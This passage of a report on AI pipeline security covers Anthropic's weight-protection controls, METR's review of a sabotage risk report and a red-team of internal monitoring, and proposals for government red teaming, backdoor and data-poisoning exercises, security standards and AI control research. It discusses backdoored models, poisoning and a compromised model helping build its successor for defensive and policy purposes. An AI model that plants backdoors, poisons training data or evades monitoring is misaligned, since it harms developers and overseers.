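| Two-party approval for access to weights | Both, if it also covers changes | In place |
| Running only approved programs | Both | In place |
| Checking that outputs come from specific weights | Tampering | Prototype |
| Central records of all critical AI development work | Both | Goal for 1 January 2027 |
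| Major hardening against compromise of weights and training | Both | Goal for 1 July 2027 |
| Controls on insiders, up to the chief executive | Both | Recommendation to the industry |

The clearest example of a measure against tampering is a prototype described in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), which runs on live traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic developed it because sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training, to sabotage Anthropic's work or make the models serve the attackers' goals. During the project, Anthropic also began signing all of its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare, harmless fault. The prototype wouldn't reveal a backdoor already in the approved weights.

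Anthropic has also built test versions of its main systems under extreme security, partly to measure how much that security would reduce productivity. It did not focus on making physical security equally strict. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to put some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

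The ASL-3 protections largely leave out the attackers that Banerjee and Aarne fear most, states and executives. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim that it can stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day exploits, and says that no leading AI developer can.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers across the industry make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use their models to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to consider unauthorised changes to models and restrict everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, and describes its roadmap targets as "not hard commitments".

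The timing is also a concern, because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly reach that level of automation as early as the beginning of 2027, several months before the deadline for its main hardening work.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". His main objection is that Anthropic would decide for itself whether its case for safety was strong enough. He says this requires outsiders to trust the company, and that even people who trust Anthropic may not want every competitor to judge itself in the same way. He does welcome the recommendation to restrict insiders up to the chief executive.

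### Which claims have outsiders checked?

Nearly everything in the table is Anthropic's own account. The public version of its August 2026 risk report lists ten controls for protecting weights and says six have caveats, but the caveats are redacted. ai.rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six controls they affect. There are good reasons to keep such details from attackers, but without them customers can't judge how well the controls work.

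METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit serious sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence and reasoning and did not try to change the weights without permission.

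A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise gives outsiders better evidence than a list of controls would, but it tested only one part of the company's defences.

Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside reviewers usually get. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support them. These evaluators could fill some of this gap if their access lets them test who can alter data, filters and weights.

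### What should rules cover?

Official guidance and law also apply to pipeline security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a secure-development profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A. In the European Union, the AI Act sets security duties for general-purpose models, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products.

A rule's wording determines which parts of the development pipeline it protects. A duty to keep weights confidential doesn't require a company to detect altered ones. A duty that begins when a product goes on sale may come too late to prevent data poisoning, and may never apply to a coding agent that the company uses only internally. To cover attacks in which a compromised model helps build its successor, a rule would need to protect the integrity of data, filters, training code and weights during development, including for models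 used only internally.

### Banerjee and Aarne's proposals

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies lack the expertise to defend themselves against intelligence services and that the market won't pay for enough research. They propose four things the US government could do.

**Government-led red teaming.** Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems, while specialist firms try to poison or backdoor models. They separate these tasks because few teams are good at both. They cite the precedent of Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on US military networks and infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The team succeeded, which exposed weak defences and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

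The specialist firms would work on copies of the training systems, because corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars. They would begin with full access and lose advantages round by round, which would show how much protection is enough to stop them. Banerjee and Aarne admit that the copies may not be realistic, and that they don't know how to test poisoning of the initial training data, since later training might remove the poisoning's effects.

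Splitting the exercise also means nobody tests whether defenders would notice a complete attack, from the stolen login to the backdoored model. The government would classify the results and share anonymised lessons among the companies. Classifying the results would keep attackers from using them as a guide, but customers would have to rely on assurances they can't check.

The programme would start with one or two volunteers and add two or three companies in the second year. By the third year, it could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts or those designated as critical infrastructure. A mandatory stage is hard to reconcile with Banerjee and Aarne's claim that their plan avoids regulatory burdens.

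**Voluntary NIST standards.** These would combine protection against theft and tampering at three levels, based on RAND's security levels for model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SL3) | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 people and up to $1 million |
| 2 (SL4) | Ordinary operations by capable intelligence agencies | About 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
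| 3 (SL5) | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | About 1,000 people, several years and up to about $1 billion |

The standards would cover data provenance, access controls, insider threats and ways to prove to users which model and standing instructions they are getting. Banerjee and Aarne would start with Level 1 because the higher levels need more research. That is practical, but for some time the standards would not address attacks by the states they consider most likely to attack.

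Anthropic's policy says the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. This goes beyond voluntary standards and would partly answer thezvi's objection, though he also sees a danger in giving a government that power.

**An information-sharing centre** would let AI developers, data-centre operators and national security agencies warn each other about attacks. If one company found poisoned documents on the public web, for example, others could search their own training data for them. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for an AI information-sharing centre, but Banerjee and Aarne say it would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI and leave out the companies that develop it.

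Antitrust law may discourage competitors from sharing details of data poisoning, so Banerjee and Aarne want explicit legal protection for companies that do. AI companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but governments don't take part and the exchanges lack that protection. Even with it, a company might hesitate to report that its best-selling model could have a backdoor.

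**New research programmes.** The government's advanced research agencies would hire three programme managers, one each for detecting compromised models, securing AI infrastructure, and AI control. AI control means monitoring and restricting possibly compromised models while they work. The detection programme would have one team plant backdoors and another look for them, building on TrojAI, an earlier US intelligence research programme. To attract specialists, Banerjee and Aarne suggest a San Francisco Bay Area office, part-time posts for people who can work only a day or two a week, and placements of 6 to 12 months for company researchers.
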